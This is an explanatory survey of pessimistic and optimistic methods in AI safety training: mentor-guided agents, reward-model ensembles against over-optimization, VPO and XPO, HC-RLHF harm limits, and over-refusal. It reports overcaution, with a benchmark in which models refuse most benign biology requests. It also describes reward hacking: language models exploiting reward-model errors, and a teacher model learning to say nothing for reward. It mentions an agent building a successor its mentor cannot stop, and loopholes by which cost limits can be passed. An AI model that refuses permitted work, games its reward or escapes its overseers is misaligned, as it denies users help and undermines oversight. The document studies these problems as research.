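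Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, tested worst-case caution in a small simulation without a mentor. An agent chose among ten options for up to 25 steps, and the episode ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a threshold. A guardrail blocked any option whose probability of harm was too high under some plausible theory. A guardrail that used many theories blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward, while one that used few theories allowed frequent explosions. Intermediate settings did about as well as averaging the theories' estimates of harm, so using the worst case had no clear advantage. Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor as a possible remedy for excess caution.

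### Can the agent outdo its mentor?

The performance theorem guarantees only that the agent will do at least as well as the mentor, but Cohen and Hutter give an example in which it does better. The mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5, so the mentor averages 0.75. They prove that in the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time, whatever $\beta$ is, and so earns more than the mentor. They also expect a 99% pessimistic agent to outperform humans by using patterns that people overlook but that are 99% certain given the evidence.

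The coin example only weakly supports this, because the mentor has already demonstrated both actions many times. It shows that the agent can choose better among familiar actions. The agent still can't achieve a goal that requires something new unless the mentor does it first. A mentor who sometimes takes the right action by chance can be enough, though. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy showing that, for a finite set of hypotheses, an agent can approach the best possible reward if its mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

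### Golden handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, present a simpler agent with one or more mentors. True rewards still lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's world-models allow rewards as low as $-L$. The agent maximizes its average reward over all the models, so its caution comes from the size of the possible loss instead of a worst-case rule. It hands control to a mentor when its expected value falls to $-1$ or below. If $p$ is the probability of receiving $-L$ forever, that value is at most $1-(L+1)p$. With $L = 999$, a 0.2% chance of that outcome is enough for the agent to hand over control.

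They prove that the agent's own policy never causes $E$ before a mentor does if

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes $E$ and $C$ is a constant. Unlike the 2020 bound, this one does not depend on the prior weight of the true world. But protection against events one bit more complex doubles $L$, which also doubles the bound on how often the agent must hand over for safety.

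The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times to learn. At step $t$, a handover starts with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and lasts $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ steps, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The number of steps, out of the first $T$, on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows little faster than $T^{2/3}$. The 2020 paper gives no such rate. This rate is still slow in practice. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a handover around the millionth step lasts about 230 steps and the gap before the next averages about 100, so a mentor is in control roughly 70% of the time. Around the billionth step, the share is still about a quarter.

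Ebtekar and Cohen argue that combining optimism about opportunities with pessimism about dangers requires extra assumptions, because the agent must tell the two apart. DOPE and SOOPER use a cost function to do so. The golden handcuffs agent is pessimistic about everything, so it doesn't need a cost function, but it blocks good novelties along with bad ones. It might also build a successor without this pessimism, which a mentor may be unable to stop.

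### Pessimism about what the mentor would do

A related approach applies pessimism to predictions of human behaviour. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that deliberately underestimates how likely a human demonstrator is to take each action. If its plausible models give an action probabilities of 20%, 15% and 0%, it uses 0%. Its probabilities for all the actions then add up to less than 100%, and it asks for help with probability equal to the remainder.

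Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose keeping a reward-seeking agent close to this imitator, because an ordinary imitator assigns some probability to simple behaviour that no human would show. They demonstrated the problem with a language model that played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. A penalty budget limited how far the teacher could depart from the original model. The teacher learned to say nothing, since the student's empty replies counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and chose the original model's over those of the agent with the larger budget 89% of the time.

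Nobody yet knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the important possibilities.

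## Ensembles of reward models: when optimism about the goal backfires

An optimistic robot can check its guess about reward by acting on it. SOOPER's race car drove a promising route and then received the reward its designers had defined. Developers of language models usually can't measure reward this way, because they have no formula for how good an answer is. Instead, they train a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts which answers people prefer.

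The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$ such that

$$P(\text{a person prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}.$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. Developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores. They normally subtract a penalty from the score, $\beta$ times the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model.

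### Searching for overrated answers

In a bandit problem, trying an overrated option lowers its estimated reward. This correction doesn't happen when the reward model is the only source of reward, because the model gives the option the same mistaken score every time.

Even without an optimistic bonus, a search for high scores finds the reward model's mistakes. Suppose 100 answers are equally good and the reward model's errors are random, with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the highest-scoring answer is overrated by 2.5 points. Searching through more answers turns up larger errors. In *over-optimization*, the language model's scores keep rising while the true quality of its answers levels off and then falls.

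Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, simulated the risk with three options, the worst of which had the most uncertain estimate. They drew 1,000 sets of estimates and each time started from a policy that chose all three options equally often. Updating the policy without accounting for uncertainty in the estimates made it worse than this starting point in 39% of cases, compared with 0.15% when the policy moved less towards uncertain options. An optimistic bonus would have moved the policy further towards the uncertain option, where a large overestimate is most likely.

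### Five reward models, two answers

An ensemble of reward models shows some of this uncertainty. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave widely different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman, so some of those scores must be wrong.

Suppose five reward models score two answers. People would give answer A, which is short and correct, a 6, and answer B, which is padded and overconfident, a 3.

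| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 6 | 5 | 5.8 | 7 |
| B | 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 10 |

Under the maximum, which is the optimistic estimate, B scores three points higher than A. One model that overrates an answer is enough to produce a high maximum, so adding models makes this rule easier to exploit. B also has the higher mean. A scores higher under the minimum and the variance penalty, because both penalize disagreement between the models.

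### Two experiments from 2023

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the training comparisons and later scored the results. The five reward models in each ensemble were much smaller, with 44 million parameters each in the main tests, and differed only in their random seeds. In some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, because human raters disagree about 25% of the time.

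The first test used *best-of-n* sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimization, but the mean did when labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

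Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The two pessimistic rules reduced over-optimization, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on the mean, but only by about 20% when it trained with a variance penalty. Training on the mean evidently drew the language model towards answers that only some of the reward models overrated.

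In this experiment, "true" quality meant the gold model's score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) instead used human comparisons for two of its three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and acting as a helpful assistant. The third task was to write factually accurate news summaries. The researchers also varied the ensembles more, pretraining five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuning each one five times per task, for 25 reward models per task and size.

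On comparisons like those in the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they were not interchangeable as targets for optimization. When two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time.

For Reddit summaries, the researchers measured how often a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above one from the starting model. The ensembles in this comparison averaged their members' scores.

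| Reward model used to choose | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with separate pretraining | 90.0% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. A second evaluation, using a general language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, showed more over-optimization after reinforcement learning.

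The minimum did worse than the other rules overall, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. This seems to conflict with the results of Coste and colleagues, whose reward models were much smaller and in some cases trained on noisy labels. Those conditions produce large random errors, which show up as disagreement between the models. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the pessimistic rules did slightly better than the mean on Reddit summaries when the reward models were small.

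### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found several flaws that ensembles did not prevent. In the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons contained lists. After training against an ensemble, about half of the language model's answers did. Reddit summaries doubled in length and contained much longer passages copied from the original post. News summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because leaving out details reduces the chance of error.

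In the five-model example, suppose answer C is a needless list that gets scores of 8, 9, 9, 9 and 10, although people would give it a 4. Its mean is 9, its minimum is 8, its maximum is 10, and its mean minus half the variance is 8.8. Every rule ranks C above A. C's scores vary no more than A's, so their spread doesn't reveal the error.

A simple model of the errors explains why. Let $r^*$ be an answer's true reward, $b$ an error common to every reward model, and $e_i$ an independent random error with variance $\sigma^2$. Model $i$ gives the score

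$$r_i = r^* + b + e_i.$$

Averaging $k$ scores reduces the variance of the random part to $\sigma^2/k$ but leaves the shared bias $b$ unchanged. Disagreement between the models measures only $\sigma$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for policies. As an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the resulting policy approaches the one that suits the true reward. If the models share a bias, the policy instead approaches the one that suits the biased average, so adding models brings the language model closer to the wrong target.

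Banerjee and colleagues assumed in their simulation that errors are random and average zero, so the drop from 39% to 0.15% depends on there being no shared bias. In some of their language model experiments, they had another model generate a range of plausible scores and defined the true reward as the middle of that range, so those experiments could not have revealed a shared bias either.

Reward models are most likely to share errors on answers far from their training data. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers in the training data, but underestimate it for answers very different from those. Optimization pushes a language model towards such answers, where reward models with similar training may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

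### One formula for the different rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules that Coste and colleagues tested from one principle. They treat an answer's reward as a probability distribution $p$, such as one that gives each of the five scores equal weight. An imaginary adversary may shift weight towards the low scores, but pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence between its distribution $Q$ and $p$. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can achieve:

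$$r_{\text{pess}} = \min_Q \left\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) \right\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right].$$

If $\beta$ is very large, the penalty for changing the weights is too high for the adversary to move them, and the result is the mean. If $\beta$ is close to zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, which gives the minimum. If the rewards follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula becomes $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the mean minus the variance penalty.

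Changing both minus signs in the right-hand expression to plus signs gives the optimistic version, $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$. With $\beta = 1$, it raises A from its mean of 6 to 6.2 and B from 7 to 8.8. B's lead grows from 1 point to 2.6 only because B's scores vary more than A's.

The formula also shows when the variance penalty is too harsh. With $\beta = 0.5$, the exact pessimistic reward for B is 2.8, but the variance penalty gives $7 - 8 = -1$. That is below the five models' lowest score, so no reweighting could produce it. The approximation fails here because B's scores don't follow a normal distribution and the penalty is large.

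Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as a default for small ensembles, because such ensembles have too few models to reveal the finer shape of the distribution. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71%. Their paper is theoretical and does not test whether the formula improves a language model. Any error in $p$ also carries over into the formula's result. Answer C still wins at $\beta = 1$, with a score of 8.8.

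### Pessimism built into training

More recent methods build pessimism into the training process, and some of them don't need an ensemble. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looks for unfamiliar answers directly. It calls an answer unsupported if it contains a token (a word or part of a word) that has no chance of appearing at that point, according to the reward model's training data. Guessing would match a gold model on 50% of comparisons. The paper's reward model matched it on 75.9% of comparisons between supported answers, but only 58.1% of those between unsupported ones. Unsupported answers also became more common as training went on.

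The BSPO algorithm gives every unsupported token the lowest possible value and doesn't change the values of the others. A general penalty for uncertainty would also lower the values of good, familiar answers. But BSPO may not stop errors such as the overuse of lists, because lists appeared in the human comparisons and the tokens that form them could count as supported.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, instead train the reward model against the answers it would choose. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and repeats three steps:

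1. A language model writes several answers to each prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.
2. Training lowers the scores of the chosen answers relative to those of answers from a reference model.
3. The same update penalizes the reward model for any loss of accuracy on the human comparisons.

If the comparisons support an answer's high score, lowering it makes the reward model less accurate, so the score tends to stay high. An overrated answer's score can drop with little loss of accuracy if no comparison supports it. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n sampling with an ordinary reward model beat human-written summaries 32.0% of the time, and PET raised this to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues also trained language models on PET's scores without any KL penalty. The models moved far from where they started and still performed well. On a film review task where the researchers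 knew the true reward, the models achieved significantly higher reward than the other methods tested.

Many developers skip the reward model and use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model directly on the comparisons. DPO can over-optimize too, because it still relies on an implied reward, which measures how much more likely an answer has become than it was under the starting model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the minimum rule to DPO. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate subsets, trains one language model on each and gives every answer the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it. It then rescales these probabilities so that they add up to 1.

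Suppose three models give these probabilities to three possible answers:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Minimum | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Z | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.17 |

This leaves out a correction that puts the models on a common scale. Model 2 alone would choose Z most often, but PEPO chooses X, which all three models rate fairly highly. No one can list every possible answer to a real prompt, so the program draws an answer from one model and accepts it with probability equal to the minimum divided by that model's probability for the answer. Here it accepts 60% of draws. It takes longer to answer when the models disagree.

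For a finite set of prompts and answers, Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO competes with any policy whose answers the data cover well. DPO lacks this guarantee unless the data cover all the policies it might choose. PEPO improved on DPO in tests with models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. But the members of its ensemble are small add-ons to the same pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles with shared pretraining were less diverse. Splitting the comparisons among the members makes their random errors more independent but does not remove any bias from the raters or the pretraining.

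### What too much pessimism costs

Answer B's scores of 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10 could also belong to an excellent answer that one reward model scored too low. The pessimistic rules would still reject it. For the rule that uses the minimum score, the problem gets worse as the ensemble grows, because an extra model can lower the minimum but never raise it.

The KL penalty has a similar drawback. It treats distance from the starting model as a sign of danger, but a much better model may also have to be far from it. Xu and colleagues argue that the penalty is therefore too pessimistic about some good policies and not pessimistic enough about some bad ones. PET's results without a KL penalty support the claim that it is too pessimistic about some good policies.

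With a fixed set of comparisons, a pessimistic learner cannot find out which good answers it has rejected, just as the cautious chooser who stays with option A never learns that B is better. But testing an answer can be as easy as having someone read it.

### Optimism when people keep judging

In *online* RLHF, the developer collects new comparisons during training, using answers from the current model. *Offline* RLHF uses only comparisons collected beforehand. Online training tests the optimistic choice of B. If the reward model uses the mean scores, it predicts that people will prefer B to A in about 15 of 20 comparisons. If the true rewards are 6 for A and 3 for B, they would prefer B in only about one. Retraining on those results lowers B's score, so the mistake wastes little more than the raters' time.

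Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, present a method, VPO, that uses optimism online and pessimism offline. The only difference is a sign. Let $\ell(r)$ measure how badly a reward function $r$ fits the comparisons, and let $J^*(r)$ be the highest value that any policy could achieve if $r$ were true, after the KL penalty. VPO chooses

$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \left\{ \ell(r) - s\,\alpha\, J^*(r) \right\}, \qquad s = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{online} \\ -1 & \text{offline,} \end{cases}$$

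where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose one reward function has a loss of 50.0 and promises a value of 4, while another has a loss of 50.2 and promises 7. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the online totals are 49.6 and 49.5, so VPO chooses the more promising function. Offline, they are 50.4 and 50.9, and it chooses the other one. In both cases it avoids calculating a range for every answer, which is impractical for a large language model.

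Comparisons depend only on differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every answer's score would raise $J^*$ without changing the fit to the comparisons. Cen and colleagues prevent this by requiring the average reward of a fixed reference policy to be zero. With this restriction, VPO becomes DPO with an extra term that pushes the language model away from the reference policy online and towards it offline. The textbook-style overview *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes VPO as a remedy for standard RLHF's failure to account for uncertainty in the rewards.

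In offline experiments, Cen and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice science questions. DPO's accuracy fell significantly after 1,000 training steps, while VPO's held steady. The online differences were small. After three rounds of training on general conversations, VPO scored 22.15 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark and 7.61 on MT-Bench, compared with 22.19 and 7.46 for DPO.

There is a stronger theoretical case for online optimism. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, studied online DPO, which collects judgements on whatever answers the current model happens to write. If the starting model almost never writes the best answer, nobody gets to judge it. They construct a case with only two possible answers in which, with a fixed positive probability, online DPO stays at least 1/8 below the best achievable value for

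$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds. With a KL weight $\beta$ of 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds, and with 0.005 it is about 36 billion. A smaller penalty allows the model to move further from its starting point, but does not lead it to the answer it is missing.

Their own algorithm, XPO, adds a term to DPO that lowers the probability of answers typical of the starting model. This leaves more probability for unusual answers, which raters can then judge. The number of comparisons it needs does not grow exponentially as $\beta$ shrinks. In a preliminary test with an 8-billion-parameter model, XPO scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2.0 after three rounds, against 27.3 for DPO without the extra term. Xie and colleagues caution that changing the random seed can shift such scores by 3 or 4 points, so this result is weak evidence.

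### Whose judgement counts

Feedback corrects an overly optimistic guess only if it comes from the true objective. When the same reward model is used to choose answers and to score them, an answer it wrongly rates highly counts as a success.

New labels from a different model only partly solve this. The online language model tests of both VPO and XPO used AI judges. As Cen and colleagues note, VPO's calculation is the same whether labels come from people or AI, but their theorem measures regret against the reward function that generated the labels. If an AI judge overrates needless lists, an optimistic learner can explore efficiently and still learn that bias. These experiments therefore test optimism about an AI judge's preferences, with no human labels to correct the judge.

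Human labels can fail in the same way if raters cannot recognize a good answer. Xie and colleagues hope that RLHF can go beyond human ability because checking a proof or a program is often much easier than writing one. Where checking is easy, optimism can find answers that people would not have thought of. But when advice is persuasive and contains a hidden error, raters may reward it for being persuasive, and further comparisons would reinforce the mistake.

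A developer following the asymmetric rule should therefore use an optimistic reward estimate only if trustworthy judgements of the new answers will arrive in time to correct it. If the set of comparisons is fixed, the developer has reason to be pessimistic about reward as well as harm, even when a separate cost model enforces the limit on harm. Coste and colleagues used a fixed set and left open whether ensembles would help as much if people kept supplying new comparisons.

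## Training a language model under a tested limit on harm: HC-RLHF

With a single reward score, an answer's helpfulness can make up for its harmfulness. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the two qualities by having raters compare each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For a question about how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer wins on helpfulness and a refusal wins on harmlessness. Raters agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on harmlessness, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall judgement.

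A reward model $r$ learns from the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model $c$ from the harmlessness comparisons. The raters also marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and training pushes the cost of unsafe answers above zero and that of safe ones below it. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average instead:

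$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau,$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ the answer. Training adjusts a penalty weight on cost as OptPess-PrimalDual does, which gave a better balance than any of seven fixed weights.

Three rounds of Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, cut the share of answers that human raters marked as harmful from 53.08% to 2.45%. The raters also found the final model more helpful. But Safe RLHF doesn't check whether the finished model meets the limit on harm on new prompts.

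### A stricter limit, then a test

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added that check. Their method, HC-RLHF, has four steps:

1. It divides the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. It trains a candidate for high reward on the training set, under a limit stricter than $\tau$.
3. The candidate answers the $m$ test prompts and the cost model scores the answers. From their average $\bar c$ and standard deviation $s$, the program computes an upper bound on the candidate's true average cost:
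$$U = \bar c + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}.$$
4. If $U \le \tau$, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The user chooses $\delta$, the acceptable probability of returning a model that breaks the limit. The multiplier $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. The experiments set $\delta$ to 0.1, which makes $t$ about 1.28 for large samples.

Suppose the limit is 0 and a candidate's test answers have an average cost of −0.5 with a standard deviation of 5.

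| Test answers | Margin | Upper bound $U$ | Result | Margin by Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.32 | 0.82 | No solution | 8.58 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.15 | No solution | 4.29 |
| 400 | 0.32 | −0.18 | Pass | 2.15 |
| 4,000 | 0.10 | −0.40 | Pass | 0.68 |

The t-test is exact only if the average follows a normal distribution, which is a good approximation for large samples unless a few extreme costs dominate. Hoeffding's inequality, in the last column, doesn't require a normal distribution, only a known range for the costs (here −20 to 20). With this inequality, the same candidate would need about 7,400 answers to pass.

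The training limit includes a much larger margin. It requires $\bar c + K s \le \tau$, with

$$K = 4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt B} + 2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}}{\sqrt m},$$

where $B$ is the number of samples in a training step. With 128 samples per step and 4,000 test answers, $K$ is about 0.5. For a standard deviation of 5, the candidate must then reach an average of about −2.5 in training, although −0.1 would be enough to pass the test. The extra margin is there because training adjusts the model to its own prompts thousands of times, which makes its costs on them look better than they will on new ones.

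HC-RLHF follows only the pessimistic half of the asymmetric rule. It uses the reward model's score without an optimistic bonus and penalises distance from the starting model. This suits a method that trains on a fixed set of comparisons.

### No Solution Found

The option of returning nothing comes from the *Seldonian framework*, which Philip Thomas and colleagues published in 2019. An algorithm in this framework must satisfy

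$$\Pr\big(g(\text{output}) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $g$ measures unsafe behaviour, here the true average cost minus $\tau$. "No Solution Found" has a $g$ of zero by definition, so an algorithm with too little data can always satisfy the condition by returning it.

The algorithm can return an unsafe model only if the model's true average cost is above $\tau$ while $U$ is at or below $\tau$. The true average cost is then above its upper bound $U$, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

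Even with this guarantee, more than 10% of the models that pass may be unsafe. If a developer's candidates are all slightly over the limit, up to a tenth of them will pass, and all of those will be unsafe. Retrying after a failure also weakens the guarantee. If ten candidates are exactly at the limit and each gets its own fresh test, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pass. A developer who plans several attempts should divide $\delta$ among them.

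The developer decides what to do after a failed test, and might return to the base model, as Chittepu and colleagues suggest. SafeOpt and DOPE also have fallbacks, but their users know in advance that these respect the limit, whereas a language model's starting point may not. Alpaca-7B gave harmful answers to more than half of the evaluation prompts, so releasing it after a failed test could be worse than releasing the candidate. A result of "No solution" is safe only if the developer then releases nothing or has another model known to be safe.

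### HC-RLHF against Safe RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. They first fine-tuned each on the Alpaca instruction data, then used a public data set with separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmfulness. The HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF versions used the same reward and cost models.

The cost model rated 97% to 99% of HC-RLHF's answers as safe. On prompts where both methods gave safe answers, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's answer higher 70% of the time for Llama and 92% for Qwen2.5. The differences were smaller when GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, compared answers to 100 new prompts.

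| Model | Judged on | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

With so few prompts, the leads in harmlessness are only borderline evidence. The leads in helpfulness are clearer, but tightening a limit can't raise the highest reward available under it, so those leads must come from some other difference between the training runs.

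To check the guarantee, the researchers ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, with 1,000 resampled training examples each time and a limit of 0. They then evaluated each resulting model on a large held-out set and found none unsafe. If the true failure rate were 10%, all 30 runs would be safe only 4% of the time, so the result supports the promised rate. But every candidate passed its test, so the experiment shows that the strict training limit works and gives little evidence about whether the test would catch a bad candidate.

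A second experiment with Llama lowered the limit in steps from 0 to −12, with one run per setting. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five.

### Measured harm and real harm

The test accounts for sampling error in the prompts and answers, but it assumes that the cost model's scores are correct. In Safe RLHF, a cost model trained on data from all three rounds agreed with the raters' safe or unsafe labels 85.8% of the time. If the cost model's errors lower the measured average by 1, a candidate that scores −0.5 has a true average of 0.5. That candidate would pass comfortably with 4,000 test answers, and more answers would make it more certain to pass.

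Testing on new prompts doesn't help with errors in the cost model, because the same cost model is used in both training and the test. An ensemble of cost models would help only with errors that its members don't share.

Another weakness of HC-RLHF's cost model is that nothing ties a cost of zero to the boundary between safe and unsafe. Dai and colleagues had used safe and unsafe labels to fix the zero point, but Chittepu and colleagues left them out and trained on comparisons alone. In later work with a cost model trained this way, the starting model's average cost was about zero. A limit of zero there means roughly "no more harmful on average than before training", which is a weak safeguard if the starting model is often harmful.

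A developer could reduce both problems by having people label a random sample of the candidate's answers and testing those labels instead. If they find no harmful answers among 45, the developer can be 90% confident that the true share of harmful answers is below 5%. Showing that it is below 0.1% at the same confidence takes about 2,300 answers, all labelled harmless. Raters make mistakes too, but the language model has not trained directly against their judgement of these answers.

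The limit also applies only to the average cost, which leaves the same loophole as in OptPess-LP. The loophole is wider here because costs can be negative, so answers that are safer than necessary offset dangerous ones. If 99% of answers cost −5 and 1% cost 50, the average is −4.45. Limiting the excess over zero, as Moghimi and Ávila Pires did for their simulated car, would prevent this. Very rare harms may not appear in the test. A kind of answer that occurs once in 10,000 has a 67% chance of being absent from a sample of 4,000.

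Finally, the guarantee assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. People trying to misuse a model look for prompts on which it fails, so the assumption is least realistic for deliberate misuse, where the potential harm is greatest.

### Successors in 2026

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replaced the average with a comparison of whole cost distributions. Their method, RAD, ranks the costs of the trained model's answers and those of the starting model's answers, then compares the two lists rank by rank. If $Q(q)$ is the cost at rank $q$, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, RAD requires

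$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{start}}(q) - Q_{\text{trained}}(q)\big)_+\,dq \ge \kappa.$$

The plus sign means that ranks where the trained model is worse count as zero. The weights $w$ let a developer concentrate on the most harmful answers.

This requirement also has a gap, because a model can meet it while some ranks get worse. With equal weights and $\kappa = 10$, a model can lower nine tenths of the ranks by 12 and raise the worst tenth by 30. It passes because the weighted reductions total 10.8 and the increase isn't subtracted. Chittepu and colleagues prove that risk falls by the full $\kappa$ only if no weighted rank gets worse, and they report that such worsening typically shrinks towards zero during training. RAD also lacks a held-out test like HC-RLHF's.

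When RAD put all the weight on the answers with the highest cost scores, the cost model judged 97% of its answers safe, compared with 92% when RAD used equal weights, 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the starting model. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini judged the version that weighted only the highest-cost answers less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%. A version with exponentially rising weights had a wider margin over Safe RLHF, and was judged less harmful in 28.0% of comparisons and more harmful in 19.9%.

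*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents LARA, which applies the limit when the language model answers, without changing the model itself. The simplest version uses best-of-n sampling and picks the answer with the highest $r - \lambda c$, where $r$ is the reward and $c$ is the cost. A search on a small set of prompts finds the $\lambda$ at which the average cost just meets the limit. With the $\lambda$ of 0.6 found for Llama 3.2-3B, an answer with a reward of 5 and a cost of 4 scores 2.6 and loses to one with a reward of 3 and a cost of −1, which scores 3.6. A developer can change the limit without retraining, but it still applies only to the average cost, and meeting it depends on the prompts used in the search.

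When the researchers varied $\lambda$, the scores that separate reward and cost models gave the chosen answers changed a lot, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed. Chittepu and colleagues think GPT-4o-mini combines helpfulness and harmlessness into a single judgment of quality, since its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73. The measured harm may also have fallen more than the real harm did. Human ratings could help determine which explanation is right.

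### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses every request would pass almost any test of average harm. Only the reward for helpfulness discourages refusal, and each extra safety margin encourages it. If the cost model scores a refusal as safer than an ordinary harmless answer, refusing harmless requests lowers the average measured harm, so the model can give more harmful answers to other requests and still pass. *Over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, is the form paralysis takes in this setting, since raters never see the answer the model would have given.

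In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) measured over-refusal in biology with 47 sets of three similar prompts about protein design. One set is about designing a protein that binds to a target, which is an ordinary human protein in the benign prompt, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline prompt, and a bacterial toxin in the dual-use prompt. They sent each prompt five times to 19 models. A separate set contained 15 openly harmful requests.

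| Model | Refused benign | Refused dual-use | Refused openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
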